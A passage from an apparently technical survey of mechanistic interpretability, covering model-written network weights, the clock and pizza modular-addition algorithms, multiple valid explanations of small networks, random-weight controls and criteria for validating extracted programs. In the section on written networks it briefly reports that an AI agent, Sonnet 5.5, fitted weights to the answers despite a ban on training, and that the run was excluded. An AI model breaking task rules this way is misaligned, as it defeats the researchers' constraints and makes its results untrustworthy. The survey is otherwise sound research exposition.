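until one number is zero. This never changes the greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and (12, 0), so the answer is 12. Both parts of the formula are easy to build from ReLUs:

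|A − B| = ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)

min(A, B) = A − ReLU(A − B)

One of the agent's networks repeats a block of three ReLU neurons 1,000 times to do this.

To test whether people could understand the networks, Mehta and colleagues had Opus 5.5 describe the best network for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session of the model, given only the task and the description, then built a new network. They did this twice for each task, and all the rebuilt networks for the 13 algorithmic tasks were again 100% accurate.

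That accuracy shows nothing about the descriptions, because sessions that received no description also built networks with 100% accuracy. Networks rebuilt from a description had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals on average, while those built without one had 2,043 times as many. The descriptions evidently conveyed a compact design, but a network of similar size could still use a different method. Comparing the networks' intermediate values would have been a more direct test of whether they used the same method.

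Better evidence came from four language tasks, on which the networks make mistakes. One network classifies sentences as positive or not, using 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a rule that reverses positive words after "not". On these tasks, the rebuilt networks' outputs had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 for networks built without a description. A description that leads a builder to repeat the original's mistakes must contain some information about how the original works.

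However, Opus 5.5 wrote the descriptions from the code that sets the weights, and that code already contains the design. The test therefore shows that the networks have short explanations, but not that anyone could find them from the weights alone. The same rebuilding test would also be useful for programs extracted from trained networks, especially ones with a distinctive pattern of errors.

### Written networks as test cases

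Goworek and colleagues suggest that written networks could become test cases for interpretability methods, as Tracr's compiled networks are. A language model can describe every neuron's purpose as it writes the weights, and it can work from an ordinary description of a game or task instead of a RASP program. This could provide many more kinds of test than sorting lists and counting letters.

The labels would be less reliable than Tracr's, though, because a language model can misdescribe what it has written. Three of Lehmann's 17 predictions failed, so someone would have to check each description by intervention before using it as an answer key. The agents can also break the rules. In one run of the study by Mehta and colleagues, Sonnet 5.5 fitted the weights to the correct answers despite the ban on training, and the researchers excluded that run.

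The range of tasks is also limited. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that classifies handwritten digits, again in one reply and with no access to the images. Its three networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Matching each image to the closest average digit image gets 82%, and a trained network of the same architecture gets 97%. An inaccurate network could still serve as a test case, since a good extraction would reproduce its mistakes. But the result suggests that current models write good networks mainly for tasks a person could program. The trained networks that researchers most want to understand do things nobody knows how to program.

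Written weights also look very different from trained ones. In the networks whose architecture the models had designed, Lehmann found that 93% of the parameters were exactly zero and 90% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. The language-task networks of Mehta and colleagues were even sparser, at 99% zeros. Some of their algorithmic networks aren't standard transformers. The one for reversing words picks a single position instead of taking a weighted average as ordinary attention does, and the one for multiplication fails with the usual 32-bit numbers.

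Many written networks are fragile too. When Lehmann added random noise to the weights of the fixed-architecture networks, the success rate fell from 51% to 31% with noise at one ten-millionth of the typical weight size, and to 5% with noise at one ten-thousandth. An extraction method that replaces parts of a network with approximations could fail on such a network for reasons that would not apply to a trained one. Of the three models that were asked for sturdier weights, two wrote networks that tolerated about 10,000 times as much noise, so better instructions may solve this problem.

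Further training has not worked so far as a way to make written weights more realistic. A single early stage of PPO training removed most of the success of Lehmann's networks, including the sturdier ones. The InterpBench method, which trains a new network to follow the steps of a known one, might be more promising. A written Breakout network could replace the compiled program, and its six working neurons would supply the variables to match. Neither Goworek and colleagues nor Lehmann reports trying this.

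## Whether a network has one program to find

Networks trained on the same task can run different programs, and several programs can fit a single network. Even so, tests on networks with known programs usually assume that a correct extraction would return the original program.

### The clock and the pizza

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method for modular addition described earlier, in which a transformer places numbers on circles and adds their angles. Their main network used five circles, each with its own frequency. Removing those five frequencies reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

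Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on sums modulo 59 and found that some used a different method. The paper calls the original method the clock and the new one the pizza. Both begin by placing each number a on circles, at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number that differs between circles. With p = 12 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90.

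The clock adds the two angles using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For 1 + 3, these give 0.87·0 − 0.5·1 = −0.5 and 0.5·0 + 0.87·1 = 0.87. The point (−0.5, 0.87) is at 120 degrees, which is the position of 4.

The pizza averages the two points instead. The average of (0.87, 0.5) and (0, 1) is about (0.43, 0.75), which is inside the circle at 60 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The MLP then has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. If the average is (x, y), a simple version computes

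u = |x| − |y|

v = (|x + y| − |x − y|) / √2

Here u is −0.32 and v is 0.61. The point (u, v) is at about 117 degrees, and the nearest number is again 4. Trained networks use a more complicated approximation with more terms.

The clock algorithm has to multiply values that depend on the two inputs, which attention makes possible. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can compute easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

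The pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. This weakness is visible in the scores that each method gives to a possible answer c:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the length of the average, which shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite points. Networks compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle can be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, the pizza network was 91.4% accurate, while a clock network got every sum right.

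Both networks were perfectly accurate when they used all their circles. The pizza network had fixed, uniform attention, and the clock network had ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, they saw a fairly sharp switch from one method to the other, and some networks seemed to combine the two. Many others used neither method. Of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged the numbers in clear circles. The rest arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those networks' methods for later study. Perfect accuracy at addition modulo 59 is therefore not enough to identify the program a network runs.

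### Different steps, same algorithm

Later researchers disagreed about how different the clock and the pizza are. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

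Each neuron in the networks responds to a group of answers close together on one circle. The output adds up the neurons' contributions, and the correct answer scores highest because it belongs to the active groups on every circle. McCracken and colleagues compare the clock and the pizza to two versions of a search algorithm that store their data differently. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that the networks compute the same map from two angles to one, but through different intermediate steps.

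Both views can be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. The coarser description explains what the networks have in common. But predicting which sums a network will answer with the least confidence requires knowing about the averaging step, which produces the extra factor in the pizza's scores. Even the pizza description leaves a step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues listed the MLP's outputs for every input to confirm that it doubles the angle, but didn't explain how its neurons do this.

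### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A harder problem is that several explanations can fit the same network at the same level of detail. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, had learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

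XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in several ways. Two of them are:

```
(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A)
```

When both inputs are 1, both inner gates in the first formula output 1, while both in the second output 0. The formulas therefore describe different computations, even though they always give the same answer.

Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. The first was to find circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, then look for every way to read their neurons as logic gates. The second was to start with an algorithm and look for groups of neurons that could hold its variables. They accepted a way of matching variables to neurons only if the network and the algorithm gave the same output after every interchange intervention, the test used for InterpBench.

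| What they counted | Test it had to pass | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No errors when run alone | 85 |
| Readings of those circuits as logic gates | Each gate's value follows from the gates before it | 45,543 |
| Placements of two candidate algorithms | Perfect agreement on interchange interventions | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms had perfect placements, so even the strictest test did not determine which one the network was running.

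One source of ambiguity is that a neuron's activation is a continuous number, while a logic gate outputs 0 or 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if a researcher counts anything above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5. The rest of the circuit will rule out some of these readings, but often more than one will remain.

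Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

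These counts exaggerate the problem for program extraction. Many of the explanations place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which makes no difference to the extracted program, as Huang and colleagues' networks for the most-frequent-letter task showed. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so there is little behaviour to test an explanation against. But two different algorithms passed every intervention, which is a problem for program extraction too.

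### Ways to narrow the choice

Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. They also doubt that a researcher should reject a very different explanation just because it has one extra component. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for everything it leaves out, or in combining several kinds of evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends different remedies depending on why several explanations fit a network. If the evidence is too weak to separate them, as when a researcher looks only at inputs and outputs, it helps to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for example by limiting their size. If the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, researchers need more targeted interventions to separate them. If several explanations still fit, the paper recommends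 reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

Another response is that a unique explanation may not be necessary. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which use different terms but make the same predictions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends partly on the concepts the reader already has and how they want to use the explanation. Someone who wants a crude way to change a network's behaviour may need less detail than someone who wants a guarantee.

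But two explanations can be equally useful on the inputs tested and still disagree on others. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises this objection to judging interpretability purely by results on practical test tasks. Success on a test task supports a broader claim only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. Someone who only wants to predict the outputs of XOR can use any correct formula, because there are no untested inputs on which the formulas could disagree. The choice between the two sorting methods in the first section matters when a list contains a repeated letter.

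### When two explanations count as the same

A researcher also needs a rule for deciding whether two interpretations are different. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples.

One way to compare networks A and B is to make two altered copies of A and one of B by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour. The next step is to check whether the first copy of A has activations closer to the second copy's or to the B copy's, then repeat the comparison with A and B exchanged. The score is near 1 if A and B run the same program, because both results should then be equally likely, and 0 if copies of the same network are always more alike.

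In the first section, this score was higher between different sorting programs than between sorting and counting programs, so it reflects how closely two programs are related, not just whether they are identical. Sun and Toneva also tried it on GPT-2 and Pythia models doing indirect object identification. Other researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. The score averaged 0.13 between the families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

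The method can detect that two networks probably run the same program without anyone knowing what the program is. But the result depends on which parts the researcher alters, because that choice determines which differences count as implementation details. The method also compares activations only through linear transformations, so it could miss a nonlinear similarity.

The rule for comparing explanations can determine the result. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean. They extracted circuits from an ordinary network and from one with 75% of its weights set to zero, then compared the ten most important attention heads in each. The overlap, measured as the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists, averaged 0.666, about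 what two lists with eight heads in common would score.

Many heads had tied scores, however, and the software had broken ties in numerical order, so both lists tended to include the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, with the circuits and scores unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028, or less than one shared head on average. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 expected by chance.

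Some other findings held up better. Sheng and Fu identified the parts of the circuit used in proofs that combine several logical rules but not in simpler proofs. Disabling these parts in the sparse network reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the simpler proofs stayed above 99%. An intervention like this is better evidence about what a circuit does than the overlap between two lists.

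### Controls with random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis at the time ran a very large number of tests without correcting for chance, so its results indicated brain activity related to the people's emotions.

The paper gives a similar example using BERT, a language model, with random weights. The model had learned nothing about language, but a simple classifier could still use its activations to predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks using sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and causal abstraction.

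Part of the difficulty is that researchers can choose the mapping between a network's activations and a program's variables. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Sutter and co-authors that, under mild assumptions, a network can be matched to any algorithm if this mapping can be arbitrarily complex. A perfect score on interchange interventions then gives no evidence about the network, because the mapping itself can do the computation.

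The paper's basic remedy is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights. If the trained network scores higher than all 20 random copies, the probability of this by chance is at most 1 in 21, just under the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can also randomise a single layer, or use a partly trained version of the network, to find where an apparent result comes from. Goworek and colleagues used a similar control when they shuffled the weights of game-playing networks before asking language models to name the game.

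When the explanation is a program, the control has to allow for the fact that a random network also computes something. A method that returns a long program with the same outputs as a random network has made no mistake. But if it returned a short sorting program for random networks and scored it about as highly as the one for a trained network, the result for the trained network would be worthless. Beating the random copies is also only a minimum requirement, since both of the XOR algorithms might pass this test, and it would not help to choose between them.

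### Four tests and a logic puzzle

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out four conditions, or axioms, that a program should meet to count as a valid description of a network. The researcher divides the network and the program into the same number of steps, and provides two translations for each step. One turns the network's activations into the program's values, and the other turns the program's values back into activations. The conditions are:

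- *Component equivalence.* Starting from the network's own state before a step, the program's version of the step gives the same result as the network's.
- *Prefix equivalence.* The program, run from the beginning up to any step, reaches the same state as the network.
- *Component replaceability.* Replacing one step of the network with the program's version leaves the final output unchanged.
- *Prefix replaceability.* Replacing all the steps up to a certain point leaves the final output unchanged.

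Each condition has to hold with probability at least 1 − ε on randomly drawn inputs, so a smaller ε means a better match. Testing the steps separately isn't enough, because small errors can add up. If each of a program's ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, up to half the final answers could be wrong.

Palumbo and colleagues tested the conditions on a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as

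(x0 or x1) and (x1 or not x2)

and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Here, making x0 true and the other two false works. The network received problems with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them solvable, and got 99.76% right.

The first layer summarizes each clause and stores the summary at the clause's second variable. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to problems that particular choices of values would solve. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network classifies the problem as solvable. The network therefore checks all the possible choices, of which there are only 32 for five variables. Computer scientists know much faster methods for large problems, so a programmer might well have guessed a different program.

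The researchers described the 34 neurons in two ways. The simpler description gives each neuron a list of choices, any of which turns it on. The other uses decision trees, which can also include choices that turn a neuron off.

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the neurons' on/off states | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Error in predicting the network's answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

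(These are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.) The simple lists match the network's outputs better but are much worse at predicting what happens inside it. A score based only on behavioural match would have ranked the less accurate account of the mechanism higher.

The results also depended on which differences the researchers ignored. The program's description of the first layer matched the network perfectly if "x0 or x1" and "x1 or x0" counted as the same clause, but ε was 0.849 if the order also had to match. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because it doesn't change the clause's logical meaning and hardly affects the second layer.

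A second case is less clear. Palumbo and colleagues applied the conditions to Nanda and colleagues' clock explanation of the modular-addition network, and found a perfect match on their test inputs. But they had counted two intermediate states as equal whenever both led to the same final results. When they instead compared the values in the middle step, rounded to one decimal place, the program and the network never matched. The clock explanation therefore predicts the network's answers and describes its steps in outline, but doesn't give the exact numbers inside it.

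Palumbo and colleagues say the conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. Two different programs could meet all four, especially if their steps are large.

### Scoring an extraction that differs from the source

A network that Tracr compiled from a program certainly carries out that program, but other programs may describe it equally well. An extraction method that returns one of these has not made a mistake. For example, suppose a method extracts one of the following programs from the compiled fraction network. The second is written partly in words:

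```
# Program A
not_x    = (tokens != "x")
fraction = 1 - aggregate(so_far, not_x)

# Program B
count    = number of "x" tokens so far
fraction = count / (indices + 1)
```

Both programs always give the same outputs as the source program, but their text differs from the source's. Program A should get full marks because its `not_x` is the source's `is_x` with 0 and 1 exchanged, so every intervention on one has a counterpart on the other. For example, setting `not_x` to 1 at the first position has the same effect as setting `is_x` to 0 there.

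Program B is harder to judge. The network has no direction for `count` because its attention head computes the average directly, but a researcher could recover the count by multiplying the average by the number of tokens so far. Program B passes if the scoring rules allow a variable to be calculated from several of the network's values, and fails if each variable must correspond to a single value. Either rule is defensible, but researchers should choose one before seeing the results, and it should not be so permissive that any program passes.

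A fair score would therefore compare the extracted program mainly with the network, and use the source program as a guide to where to look. It would start with whether the extracted program gives the same outputs as the network, including on inputs where the network is wrong. For small compiled networks, researchers can check every possible input. The score would ignore variable names, the order of independent lines, and differences that arise only for values that never occur, such as the two ways of handling negative counts that Thurnherr and Riesen found.

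The intermediate steps need their own score, based on interventions or on the four conditions above. Researchers can then use the source program to check whether the score is strict enough. Sun and Toneva's networks would be useful for this, because a counting program should score badly on a network built to sort, even though both give the right answers. The score should also be low for short programs extracted from random networks. It has to take the program's length into account too, since a network's own arithmetic would pass every other test.

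Of the programs that Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler produced, 26% were identical to the source and 73% gave the same outputs. A fair score for the decompiler must lie between these two figures.
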